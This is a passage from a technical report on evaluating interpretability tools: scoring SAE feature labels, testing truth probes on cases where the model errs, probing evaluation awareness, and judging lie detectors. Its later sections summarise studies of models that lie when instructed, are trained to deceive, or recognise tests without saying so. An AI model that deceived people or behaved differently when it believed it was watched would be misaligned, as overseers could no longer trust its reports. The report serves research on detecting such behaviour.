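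| Token | Actual strength | Predicted strength |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0 |
| judge | 4 | 5 |
| dismissed | 1 | 5 |
| the | 0 | 0 |
| appeal | 5 | 5 |

The correlation is 0.78. The scorer loses most by overestimating "dismissed". A label that gives no help would score about 0.

Simulation takes a lot of compute because it needs a prediction for every token. Paulo and colleagues proposed tests that need less, in which the scorer judges only whether the feature fires. In detection, the scorer reads whole passages and decides which ones activate the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are highlighted, and the scorer decides whether the highlighted tokens fit the label.

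The two tests can give different results. For example, a feature that fires on the word "the" only in contracts might be labelled "the word 'the'". This label does well in fuzzing because the highlighted tokens in the positive examples are all "the". It does badly in detection because almost every passage contains that word.

Two other methods take less compute but are less reliable. Surprisal scoring measures whether the label makes a passage easier for a language model to predict, and embedding scoring measures how similar the label and the passage are in meaning. When people rated how well 81 labels fitted passages, their ratings correlated at 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection, but only at about 0.33 with surprisal and embedding scores.

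Many papers, including *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), now use a simple form of detection and report the share of correct answers. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tests each label on ten passages that activate the neuron and ten that do not. The scorer was right 86.6 per cent of the time for a network designed to have sparse activity and 56.5 per cent of the time for an ordinary one. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

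### Why the strongest examples mislead

A label writer who sees only the passages that excite a feature most may describe their general subject rather than what the feature responds to. Suppose that a feature fires on 1,000 of the million tokens in a collection of texts, and that its strongest firings are all in legal documents. The label writer suggests "legal text". The full record is:

| | Legal text | Other text |
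|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | 900 | 100 |
| Feature is silent | 4,100 | 994,900 |

Precision is 900/1,000, or 90 per cent, but recall is 900/5,000, or 18 per cent. "Legal text" is a poor label because the feature does not activate on more than four-fifths of it. The feature may track something narrower that occurs mainly in legal text, such as references to earlier cases.

A test on equal numbers of firings and randomly chosen silent tokens would not reveal the problem. The label is right about 90 per cent of the firings and, because few silent tokens come from legal text, 99.6 per cent of the silent tokens, so its average score is about 95 per cent. If all the silent tokens came from legal text, the label would be wrong about every one of them, and the score would drop to 45 per cent.

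*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem in OpenAI's scores, which used five passages with top activations and five random ones. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The test can reveal the error only if "2001" appears in a random passage. If one passage in 1,000 contains "2001", about 99.5 per cent of tests will miss the error.

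Huang and colleagues checked 300 of the neurons whose labels had scored at least 0.8, which were among the best labels GPT-4 had produced. They generated sentences containing words that fitted each label, and the neurons fired on 64 per cent of them. They also searched a large body of text for tokens on which the neurons fired, and half of these fitted the label. In this report's terms, recall was 0.64 and precision was 0.50. A neuron labelled "days of the week", for example, did not fire on a "Thursday" but did fire in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence. These results show that the original scores were too high.

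Measuring both precision and recall is important because each favours a different kind of bad label. For a neuron that fires on pictures of pets, *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* shows that "animal" has perfect precision and "dog" has perfect recall, although the first is too broad and the second too narrow. The paper therefore runs two checks on scoring methods. A good score should fall when half of the correct concept labels are randomly removed from the data, and also when wrong ones are added. Only 5 of 18 scoring methods, including the F1 score and correlation, passed both checks. However, correlation failed when it was computed on a mixture of top-activating and random examples, as OpenAI had done.

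A label may also fail on a feature's weaker firings. Paulo and colleagues tested labels on firings from every tenth of the strength range. Labels written from the strongest examples were concise and good at excluding passages that did not activate the feature, but they missed many of its weaker firings. Drawing examples from the whole range helped, though it sometimes produced labels too vague to be useful. A test that uses only strong firings cannot detect the original problem or the improvement. *ScopeSAE* (2026), for example, gives GPT-4o a feature's top passages and has it return both a description and a score. Human checks of GPT-4o's answers can show that it applies the scoring rules as a person would, but not that the description holds for weaker firings.

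### Scores that do not require the label

Even a test on new passages can contain clues to the answer. Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues SAE features, stores fuzzing results along with the passages used. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined these results for 500 features of GPT-2 small. The passages that activated a feature were 17 tokens long, and in 91.3 per cent of them the feature fired most strongly on the middle token. A rule that answered "yes" whenever the middle token was highlighted, without reading the label or the text, had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the labels.

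Neuronpedia had not stored the highlighting, so Chen reconstructed it from the software. If the highlighted tokens in the negative examples were random instead, the rule would score 0.880. The result does not show that the language models used the shortcut, and they rarely followed the middle token in the few cases where it pointed to the wrong answer. But a high score on such a test is weak evidence for a label if a rule that ignores the label scores higher.

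A simple control is to shuffle the labels, so that each feature is tested with another feature's label. This serves much the same purpose as arbitrary labels for a probe. Chen used this control on new passages cut at random points, which removed the clue from the middle token. A commercial scorer's predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the features' activity when it received the right labels and 0.013 when it received shuffled ones. The labels therefore contained real information about the features, but much less than would be needed to predict their activity perfectly.

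Chance also affects the scores. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored about 250 features in each of two language models several times, changing one part of the procedure each time. When they drew new example passages from the same texts, the simulation scores of individual features changed so much that the old scores did not predict the new ones. The ten features with the best simulation or detection scores in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as two random selections would. Average scores were more stable. In the smaller model, for example, the average detection score ranged only from 0.655 to 0.688 across four collections of text.

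Fuzzing scores also changed substantially when van der Ben and colleagues only rephrased the labels. This weakness is surprising because fuzzing agreed best with human ratings in Paulo and colleagues' study. The instability may be partly due to many features having labels of similar quality, so that small changes in score alter their ranking. Whatever the cause, one score from one set of passages is not enough to conclude that one feature has a better label than another.

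### Networks that have learned nothing

A label can be correct without describing anything the network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models and on versions of them with random weights. They labelled 100 features from each SAE and scored the labels by fuzzing. The scores were similar for the trained and random versions of the largest model, which has 6.9 billion parameters, but differed more in smaller models.

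This is probably because a random network still converts each word into a consistent list of numbers. An SAE can learn a feature that fires only on "return", and "the word 'return'" is then an excellent label. In a further control, Heap and colleagues gave each word a new random list every time it occurred. Fuzzing scores dropped almost to chance, as expected if the labels depended on recognising particular words.

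Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the trained and random networks when they measured how widely each feature's activity was spread across different tokens. In the trained networks, features in later layers tended to respond to a greater variety of tokens, while those in the random networks mostly continued to respond to one or a few. Their result means that a high average label score is evidence of learned, abstract features only if the score for a random network is clearly lower. They do not claim that SAEs find nothing of interest in trained networks.

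### Near misses and supposed reasoning features

Researchers are most likely to mistake a feature that detects a word for one that detects a concept when the word and the concept usually occur together. For example, they often search for "reasoning features" by comparing step-by-step reasoning with ordinary text and selecting the features whose activity differs most. But words such as "wait" and "let" are more common in step-by-step reasoning, so a feature that detects only those words would also be selected.

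*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) explains why an SAE might represent a word such as "wait" rather than the reasoning that accompanies it. Training penalises the total activity of the features. Suppose "wait" contributes 3 units to the activations along a single direction, while the reasoning's contribution has the same Euclidean length but is spread evenly over 100 directions, with 0.3 along each. If the penalty reduces every entry by 0.5 and sets anything smaller to zero, the entry for "wait" falls to 2.5 and the entries for the reasoning all become zero. Real SAEs are more complicated, but the example shows how a sparsity penalty can keep a simple clue and remove a more varied pattern that accompanies it.

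Ma and colleagues selected the 100 best candidate reasoning features in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. They found the words and short phrases that activated each feature most strongly, then inserted a few of these into texts that contained no reasoning. This activated 45 to 90 per cent of the features, depending on the combination.

This range includes small effects, in which average activity rose by as little as 0.2 standard deviations. In the main results, which cover three of the six models, 23 to 66 per cent of the candidates showed a large effect of at least 0.8 standard deviations. Ma and colleagues tried several ways of inserting the words and counted the strongest response, which makes small effects more likely to appear by chance. The large effects are hard to explain by chance. A feature that responds strongly to a few words in ordinary text should not be labelled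 "reasoning".

Some of the remaining candidates might have responded to reasoning itself. Ma and colleagues examined 248 of them, using another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to generate a hypothesis about the pattern each feature detected. The model wrote near misses, texts that had the pattern but no reasoning, and paraphrased the reasoning passages that had activated the feature most. A near miss counted against the feature if it produced more than half of the feature's highest activation on the original reasoning texts. A paraphrase counted against it if activation stayed below 5 per cent of that maximum.

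None of the 248 features qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases that introduce a plan, such as "Let's break down", or to the formal style of textbook problems. This result is harder to interpret than the one for inserted words, because Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three near misses and three paraphrases for each feature. A determined search might find a few exceptions even to a good label. Applying the same procedure to features with well-established labels would show how often this happens. Ma and colleagues also point out that reasoning may be spread over many features, in which case no single one would pass.

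The same kind of test can improve labels as well as reject them. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a system that proposes several competing labels for a feature and writes prompts to distinguish them. The paper reports better labels than those a language model writes in a single attempt. For the feature labelled "legal text", such a system could compare a contract that cites no cases with a news article that cites several.

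### Correct labels and predictable features

A label can be correct even if few people would guess it from a handful of examples. "Numbers divisible by seven", for instance, could describe a feature perfectly. People may also find a feature easy to predict and still give it the wrong label. Suppose a feature in an image network fires on the wheels of parked cars but not moving ones. People who see a few examples might label it "wheels" and correctly predict where it fires in every new picture of a parked car. They would discover the mistake only by testing the label on a picture of a moving car.

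Earlier studies of how well people understand such features often showed participants images that activated a feature strongly and images that activated it weakly, then asked which of two new images would activate it more. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) found that people can succeed at this task by elimination. With uninformative images in place of the strongly activating ones, participants should have been right half the time, but they were right 60.0 per cent of the time for one network and 53.6 per cent for another. Subtracting these baselines reversed an earlier study's ranking of the two networks.

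Colin and colleagues therefore designed two tasks in which participants did not choose between images. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a feature, with heat maps showing where it fired, and an artificial image generated to activate it. They either clicked where they expected the feature to fire in a new image or described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence. The researchers analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people on features from six vision models. Two of the models, ViT-S and ViT-B, were trained on labelled images, and the other four were foundation models, trained more broadly to serve many purposes.

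| Model | Click score (50 is chance) | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models scored lower than ViT-B, which is about the same size, on clicks and on agreement. Models whose features fired in small, well-defined parts of an image had higher scores, with correlations of 0.91 for clicks and 0.82 for agreement. Scores were also higher for models that grouped things into broad categories as people do, for example by placing a buffalo closer to a spider than to grass. These correlations were 0.84 and 0.85 on one dataset, but weaker and not significant on a second.

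Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between click scores and how well the models classified images, divided them into regions or recognised which parts belonged to the same object. Click scores also did not correlate significantly with how closely a model matched people in judging fine visual similarities or in the parts of an image it relied on. But with only six models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 in either direction to be significant at the 5 per cent level. The correlation between click scores and classification accuracy was −0.48, so the study does not rule out that more capable models tend to have less predictable features.

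The tasks measure how well people can predict and describe features, but they are limited as tests of labels. The click task assumes that the feature fires somewhere in the new image, so it cannot show that a description such as "wheels" is too broad. Colin and colleagues also compared the written descriptions with only the nine images that made the feature fire most strongly, so they did not test weaker firings. Participants' confidence was not a reliable guide either, because they were most confident about the features of DINOv2, the model with the lowest scores for both clicks and agreement.

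## Testing a probe on inputs the model gets wrong

Researchers can distinguish a probe that tracks the facts from one that tracks the model's judgement only by testing on inputs the model gets wrong. Most tests contain few such inputs, so researchers have to score them separately and often have to construct them.

### Probe F and probe J

A model answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 900 right. Probe F matches the facts on 95 per cent of the questions, whether or not the model answers them correctly. Probe J matches the model's answer on 95 per cent, again in both groups. When the model gets a yes-or-no question wrong, its answer is the opposite of the correct one, so J matches the facts on only 5 of the 100 errors:

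| Comparison | 900 correct answers | 100 errors | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe F with the facts | 855 | 95 | 95% |
| Probe F with the model's answers | 855 | 5 | 86% |
| Probe J with the facts | 855 | 5 | 86% |
| Probe J with the model's answers | 855 | 95 | 95% |

If the model's answers express what it judges to be true, J tracks the model's judgement better than F does, even though F scores 9 points higher against the facts.

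If the model makes only 10 errors, J's score against the facts rises to 94.1 per cent. Chance typically moves a score on 1,000 questions by about 0.7 points, so the overall scores no longer distinguish the two probes. The ten errors still distinguish them, since F should match the facts on nine or ten and J on one at most. But real probes are rarely so extreme, and ten errors are too few to distinguish a probe that matches the facts on 60 per cent of errors from one that matches them on 40 per cent. Mistakes in the answer key also matter more when the model makes few errors. If the key is wrong on about 1 per cent of the questions, about ten correct answers will count as errors, and about half of the apparent errors will be spurious.

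A probe like F is only possible if the network contains the correct answer. If it doesn't, the probe will match the facts about half the time. If a probe matches the facts on 95 per cent of the model's errors, the network contained the correct answer but gave the wrong one. A probe that matches them on only 5 per cent is tracking the model's judgement. A result near 50 per cent is hard to interpret, because the questions a model gets wrong tend to be difficult and the probe may work badly on them.

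Training a probe on undisputed facts does not determine whether it tracks what is true or what the model classifies as true. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* gives the example "The city of Bissau is in Congo". A map shows that the sentence is false, but not how the model classifies it, so a probe trained with the map's label may learn something other than the model's classification.

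### Correct answers that the model rejects

In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) collected real cases of this conflict from four models with up to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered every question eight times, with some randomness in its choice of words. For questions that had received both right and wrong answers, Lu picked one of each and asked the model whether it believed the answer was correct. Lu kept a pair only if the model gave "yes" a probability of at least 0.7 or at most 0.3 for each answer. In Lu's illustration, a model answers that 14 × 14 is 197 and gives a probability of 0.86 that this is right.

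The activations came from the last token of the answer, before the model saw the question about its correctness. One of the probes was the difference between the average activations for correct answers that the model accepted and for wrong answers that it rejected. This direction combines a component for correctness with a component for the model's judgement. If the first has length 1, the second has length 2, and they are at right angles, the readings are:

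| Answer | Model's judgement | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | accepts it | 1 + 4 = 5 |
| Correct | rejects it | 1 − 4 = −3 |
| Wrong | accepts it | −1 + 4 = 3 |
| Wrong | rejects it | −1 − 4 = −5 |

The first and last rows contain no disagreement, so a test limited to them would fit both interpretations perfectly. In the two middle rows, the reading follows whichever component is longer.

In the real models, the probe usually followed the model's judgement rather than correctness. After the early layers, it mostly ranked wrong answers that the model accepted above correct answers that the model rejected. Lu also built a direction from correctness alone and tested it on a different subject. This direction still followed the model's judgement in all eight comparisons between mathematics and questions about films. When Lu estimated separate components for judgement and correctness, only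 the judgement component carried over between the subjects, and it did so in every model. The difference remained after Lu controlled for each answer's length and probability.

These results count strongly against inferring that a probe tracks correctness from its success on a new subject. They do not show how often such conflicts occur in ordinary use, because Lu kept only confident judgements on questions that a model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. Larger models may also contain more information about correctness that their judgements do not reflect.

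### Constructing disagreement cases

Common misconceptions are the easiest source of disagreement cases. Lu used questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around falsehoods that people often repeat, and found the same pattern. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* used claims that people believed in past eras. The direction that separated these claims from other falsehoods was almost perpendicular to the truth direction, which suggests that the network represents whether a claim was widely believed separately from whether it is true. A misconception is a disagreement case only if the model shares it, so researchers have to check each one with the model they are testing. Misconceptions also sound right, which is the same weakness the Sydney sentence has.

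Another method is to put a false premise in the prompt, but the model may reason from the premise without accepting it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to convince Llama 3.3 70B of falsehoods, such as that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They had another model write 20 persuasive prompts for each falsehood and used the most effective one. Llama then applied the false temperature in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. But it often abandoned the claim when challenged, and its internal representation of the claim differed from that of a fact it had learned in training. A probe that outputs "false" on such a prompt may therefore be right about the model's judgement, even though the model is acting on the premise.

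Slocum and colleagues had more success with training. They generated 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, written as if the false claim were true, and trained the model on these together with 40,000 ordinary web texts. In most cases the model then used the claim in distantly related calculations and defended it through a four-turn debate with another model. The method worked less well for claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to treat gravity as following an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to find the mistakes in a text.

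A model like this is useful for testing a probe because the researcher knows which falsehood it believes and can compare it with the original model, which does not believe it. However, Slocum and colleagues judged belief partly by using linear probes to measure how closely a falsehood resembled genuine facts. To avoid a circular argument, anyone validating a truth probe on these models has to establish the belief from behaviour alone.

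The training may also change more than the model's beliefs. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) studied models trained on false claims about subjects such as cakes and Roman concrete, and found that their internal representations were biased towards the new material. A probe could respond to this bias instead of the belief. Training on fewer documents or mixing in unrelated text reduced the bias. Another control would be a model trained in the same way on obscure but true claims.

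Training a new model for every falsehood takes time, so *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tried to train one model to treat any facts between special markers in its prompt as things it had learned. The method worked nearly as well as training on each fact separately in some tests and fell short in others, but the model's belief in the supplied facts kept rising as more facts were added to the training set. If the method improves, researchers could write a false statement between the markers to create a case where the model's belief differs from the truth.

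Ambiguous inputs let us compare a probe's reading with the model's choice when no option is more correct than another. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions in which every option is correct, to test whether a model's beliefs are consistent without also testing its ability. The cylinder with no correct direction of rotation served the same purpose in the experiments on monkeys. If a probe's reading matches the option the model picks on such questions, accuracy can't explain the match.

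### Which judgement the probe should match

A model's answer to a question may contradict its answer when asked about the same fact separately. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* used such contradictions to create conflict cases. For example, a model asked for a politician born in New York City might answer "Hillary Clinton". The researchers then asked it in a separate exchange where Clinton was born, and kept the case if its reply contradicted the first answer. In these cases the models had the information needed to recognise their mistakes, but the three models tested retracted at most about a quarter of the wrong answers when they continued writing.

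The truth probes predicted these retractions better than they predicted correctness, and were evidently closer to the model's judgement at the time than to its replies when asked separately. If the researchers had relied only on the separate replies to establish the model's judgement, they would have counted many of these readings as failures. A test of probe J therefore has to specify when and how it measures the judgement.

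### Variation when the prompt stays the same

Researchers cannot apply choice probability directly to a language model, because a fixed prompt produces the same activations each time. The model may still give different answers, because software usually picks each word at random according to the probabilities the model computes. The activations do not indicate which word the software will pick. Over a longer answer the activations begin to differ, but only because the text already differs.

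One substitute is to vary the wording. Researchers can take a question with no correct answer and ask it in six ways. If a feature reads 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4 before the three "yes" answers and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 before the three "no" answers, the "yes" reading is higher in 8 of the 9 possible pairs of one "yes" and one "no" reading. That is a choice probability of 0.89, although random readings would do at least as well one time in ten. A larger test would also need to rule out effects of the wording itself. For example, "Wouldn't you agree that ..." may encourage the model to say "yes" and also activate a feature that only detects leading questions. Researchers can use the same six wordings for many questions and subtract each wording's average from its readings, which leaves the variation that the wording alone does not explain.

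Another substitute is to keep the text fixed and add small random numbers to the activations in an early layer. If a feature in a later layer then rises and falls with the model's answer, the relation cannot come from a difference in the text. This is closer to the experiment with neurons, but noise strong enough to change the answer may push the network into states that no ordinary text produces. The noise should therefore change the activations no more than harmless rewording does. In both methods, a feature can predict the answer without contributing to it, as a bystander neuron can.

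### Changing the answer format

A probe could score as well as J by detecting that the model is about to write "yes". It would then predict the output, but we would learn little from it about the judgement behind that output. The same problem arises with neurons that prepare a monkey's eye movements, and the remedy in both cases is to change how the subject has to answer.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, used a game that makes this test easy. The prompt states a secret value, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be either an ally or a rival. The model should tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite. On every trial, the prompt assigns two new letters to the values, for instance L for 0 and K for 1. The letter the model is about to write therefore does not reveal the value it stands for, so a probe that detects only letters cannot do well. Lu made a similar check by replacing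 "yes" and "no" with X and Y, swapping their meanings and averaging the two results.

The probe should be tested on the new format without retraining, because a retrained probe can track something else. Jayabahu showed this with 14 versions of the game's instructions, all given to the same model. For each version, a probe trained on conversations with allies had to identify the true value in conversations with rivals, and the AUROC ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe, trained on one further version and left unchanged, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all 14, which suggests that the low scores came from retraining and not from instructions reversing the model's representation of the truth.

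An unchanged probe is not always better, though. Probes trained where the prompt stated the value fell to an AUROC as low as 0.282 when another model had to work out the value, but retrained probes reached 1.000. Reporting both results shows separately whether the information is still decodable and whether the original probe can still decode it.

Sometimes only the threshold needs adjusting. *When Role-playing* trained its truth probe on plain sentences and tested it on the same kind of statement inside a chat. The direction still separated true statements from false ones, but all the readings had shifted. Readings could therefore be compared within one format, but a reading of 0.7 in a chat did not mean the same thing as 0.7 on a plain sentence.

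### Being tested and taking oneself to be tested

People who study whether language models can recognise tests, often called evaluation awareness, also have to separate the facts from the model's judgement. All four combinations can occur:

| | The model treats it as a test | The model treats it as ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| It is a test | A question from a well-known benchmark | A test disguised as a customer's request |
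| It is ordinary use | A student's multiple-choice homework | An everyday request for advice |

No probe can reliably track whether an exchange is a test, because a researcher and a customer can send a model the same text, which will produce the same activations. A probe can at most detect signs in the text that usually accompany tests. Detecting those signs does not establish whether the model takes them to indicate a test.

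Many probes nevertheless use the facts as labels. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) takes the average activations for prompts written as tests, subtracts those for prompts written as ordinary use, and scores the resulting direction by how well it separates the two kinds of prompt in another dataset. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) built 480 such probes from six sets of training data and 80 layers, and compared them with random directions and with simple rules based on prompt length or special tokens. These controls are useful, but a high score would still not show that the model itself distinguished tests from ordinary use.

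The probes may not even track the signs researchers intend. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) rewrote ordinary requests in the format of a benchmark, and a standard probe classified 94.5 per cent of them as tests. Giving the requests a formal academic tone had almost no effect, so the probe was reacting to the template and not to the style. A new probe, trained on pairs in which format and purpose varied independently, misclassified only 7.2 per cent of the reformatted requests and identified all the casually written tests. Neither probe classified prompts from two well-known collections of harmful requests as tests, although researchers use those collections to test models.

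*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tries to prevent this problem by using 16 pairs of prompts matched in style, length and topic. One prompt in each pair presents the task as a user's request, and the other mentions something like a benchmark or a test. This removes the effect of format, but the probe may still be detecting words about testing. A prompt in which a teacher asks for help writing a test would be a good control.

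Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) introduced a method that comes closer to the model's judgement, because the labels depend on what the model writes. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses this method to train six probes. A model wrote out its reasoning on 100 prompts from each of eight benchmarks, and another model searched the reasoning for remarks about being tested. The first sentence of each remark was used as a positive example, and sentences of similar length and format from reasoning without such remarks were used as negative examples. Every prompt came from a benchmark, so the positive and negative examples did not differ in whether the model was really being tested.

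These labels have a different weakness, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and its sentences then become negative examples. The positive examples are all about testing, so the probe may learn to detect that topic. The paper applies its probes to a model built for studying awareness that doesn't appear in the written reasoning, where this weakness would matter most. A convincing probe would also have to predict how the model behaves when it mistakes a disguised test for a real request, or the reverse.

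### A model that says what it does not hold

Comparing a probe with the model's answers works only if the answers are sincere. When a model lies, a probe that matches the facts may reflect what the model represents as true better than its answers do.

In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave models a truthful instruction (assess the statement correctly), a deceptive one (assess it incorrectly) or a neutral one (assess it). The effect of the deceptive instruction varied widely between models. On simple affirmative statements, Llama-3.1-8B gave the factually correct verdict 97 per cent of the time under the truthful instruction and 10 per cent under the deceptive one. Gemma-2-9B fell from 98 to 16 per cent, but Mistral-7B fell only from 96 to 92 per cent.

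Long and colleagues then studied the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B just before they answered. They trained a separate probe for each of the three instructions to predict whether the model would write "True" or "False", and all three worked well. They take this as a sign that the activations still contain the factual information and that later layers turn it into a lie. But the probes were trained on the model's outputs, so they would work about as well if the activations contained only the answer the model was about to give. When Llama reverses the truth on about 90 per cent of statements, a probe that predicts its output also predicts the facts well if its sign is reversed. A better test would be to train one probe under the truthful instruction and apply it unchanged under the deceptive one, to see whether its predictions match the facts or the model's false answers.

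They also compared the average activity of SAE features. In Llama, it differed sharply between the truthful and deceptive instructions from about layer 10 to layer 16, but little between the truthful and neutral ones. Part of the difference may come from the words "dishonest" and "deceptive" in the prompt. Long and colleagues acknowledge that they did not change any activations to test what causes the lie.

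In Jayabahu's game, one version of Gemma-2-9B learned through rewards to deceive rivals, and it lied to them on every trial. A truth probe trained only on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals. With allies, the true value is always the value the model should report, so the probe could have learned to track either one. With rivals, the two values are opposites, so the AUROC for one is 1 minus the AUROC for the other. The same probe scored 0.994 for the value the model was supposed to report. The low score therefore need not mean that the model had hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

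When Jayabahu trained a probe on both kinds of conversation, it identified the true value perfectly from the same activations. This probe had about twice as many training examples, but the result does show that the activations still contained the information. The probe might have been reading a copy of the value from the prompt. In a harder version, the model had to work out the value by comparing the lengths of two queues. For one model with instructions to deceive, the value became decodable only after layer 16, compared with layer 4 when the prompt stated it, so simple copying is unlikely in that case. But none of the models lied reliably in the harder version. Training on both kinds of conversation also requires labelled examples of the model lying, which people trying to catch a new kind of lie may not have.

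### Probes that follow obedience

Instructions can also confound a test, because a model that lies on request is following an instruction as well as lying. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight existing probes on 8,916 replies from three models playing characters who deny established facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. In the first test, the false replies followed a prompt that assigned the character and the true ones followed a prompt for a helpful assistant, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. In the second test, the true and false replies both followed the character's prompt.

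A third test set truth against obedience. The model had to answer a question such as "What is 7+6?" in square brackets, and the probe had to compare a correct answer in round brackets with a wrong one in square brackets. The AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B include:

| What the probe learned from | Different prompts | Same prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
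| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to one prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

All four existing probes in the table do well in the first test but rank the answers almost backwards in the last. The new probe's perfect score in the last test is unsurprising, as von Klinski and colleagues say, because its training data included questions where the instructions demanded the wrong answer. Its result with the characters is more impressive because the training data contained no characters. There are probably other confusions to find. In a different model, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on the obedience test and on two similar ones, but scored only 0.171 when both replies followed the character's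 prompt.

Whether these results count as failures also depends on how a lie is defined. Von Klinski and colleagues define it as a statement that contradicts the answer the model gives as a helpful assistant with no reason to lie. They chose this definition because a false claim can mislead users whatever its cause. A probe that follows the flat-earther's beliefs fails by this definition, but it might be a good measure of which beliefs the model is currently acting on.

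### How to score a deception detector

To score a deception detector, researchers need replies that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that researchers do not yet have enough of these replies. Deception, in the sense that worries safety researchers, means trying to make someone believe something false for a purpose. A stick insect misleads its predators without trying to, and a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may just be reacting to the name.

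Role-play is a common source of doubtful labels. In one scenario from MASK, a test of honesty in language models, the model plays a secret service agent who has to tell the President whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied, but it described the agent's posture and steady voice, as if writing a story. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would send such prompts, it often suggested an AI safety researcher. Writing a character who lies is different from lying to the reader, so a detector that did not flag this response might be correct.

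A prompt can also change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, they found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. But after the MASK scenarios, Gemini almost always returned to its own identity once they said it could stop role-playing. They conclude that Gemini may have believed it was Qwen, which would make its claim a mistake rather than a lie.

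Unreliable labels can make a good detector score worse than a bad one. Suppose a test has 100 honest replies to ordinary prompts and 100 replies to dramatic scenarios that are labelled deceptive, but 40 of the latter are only role-play. A perfect deception detector flags only the other 60, so its measured recall is 60 per cent. A detector that flags every dramatic scenario catches all 100 and none of the honest replies, so it gets a perfect score.

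Smith and colleagues consider several ways around the problem. Researchers could look for statements that the model knows to be false, whatever its intentions, but they would still have to establish what it believes. They could label replies by whether the model's written reasoning reveals a plan to deceive. This is fairly reliable when a plan appears, but it labels deceptive replies as honest when the reasoning doesn't reveal the deception. Researchers could also use models trained to lie, but these may not hold the beliefs that they supposedly contradict. *Did You Lie* examined how researchers had verified such beliefs in seven families of models and found further evidence for this concern, including beliefs that did not carry over to new situations.

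Asking the model directly works well for ordinary beliefs if its answers stay the same when the question is rephrased, but a model keeping up a lie may answer just as consistently. Smith and colleagues therefore suggest changing the situation in ways that would matter only to a model that is trying to deceive. For example, if a model gives Alice wrong answers because it reacts to her name, it would probably continue after learning that she already knows the right ones, whereas a model trying to mislead her would have no reason to.

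## Testing by changing the feature

A probe can match a model's judgement on every disagreement case even if it reads a copy of the information that the model never uses. To find out whether a feature contributes to the output, researchers change it, run the rest of the network and compare the result with the original output. This is much easier in a neural network than in a brain, because a researcher can set any activation to any value and run the same input again.

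### Ablation, steering and swapping

Ablation removes a feature's contribution from the activations. For a set S of SAE features, the new activations are

h′ = h − Σ fᵢdᵢ (summed over every feature i in S)

where h is the original list of activations, fᵢ is how strongly feature i fires and dᵢ is its direction. To remove a probe's direction d instead, a researcher scales it to length 1 and subtracts (h·d)d, which is everything that lies along it, whether positive or negative.

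On the toy plane of statements about Paris and Toronto, the truth direction is (0.8, 0.6). Removing it makes each true statement identical to its false counterpart but keeps the two cities apart:

| Statement | Activations | After removing the truth direction |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (1.6, 1.2) | (0, 0) |
| Paris is in Canada | (−1.6, −1.2) | (0, 0) |
| Toronto is in Canada | (−2.0, 6.0) | (−3.6, 4.8) |
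| Toronto is in France | (−5.2, 3.6) | (−3.6, 4.8) |

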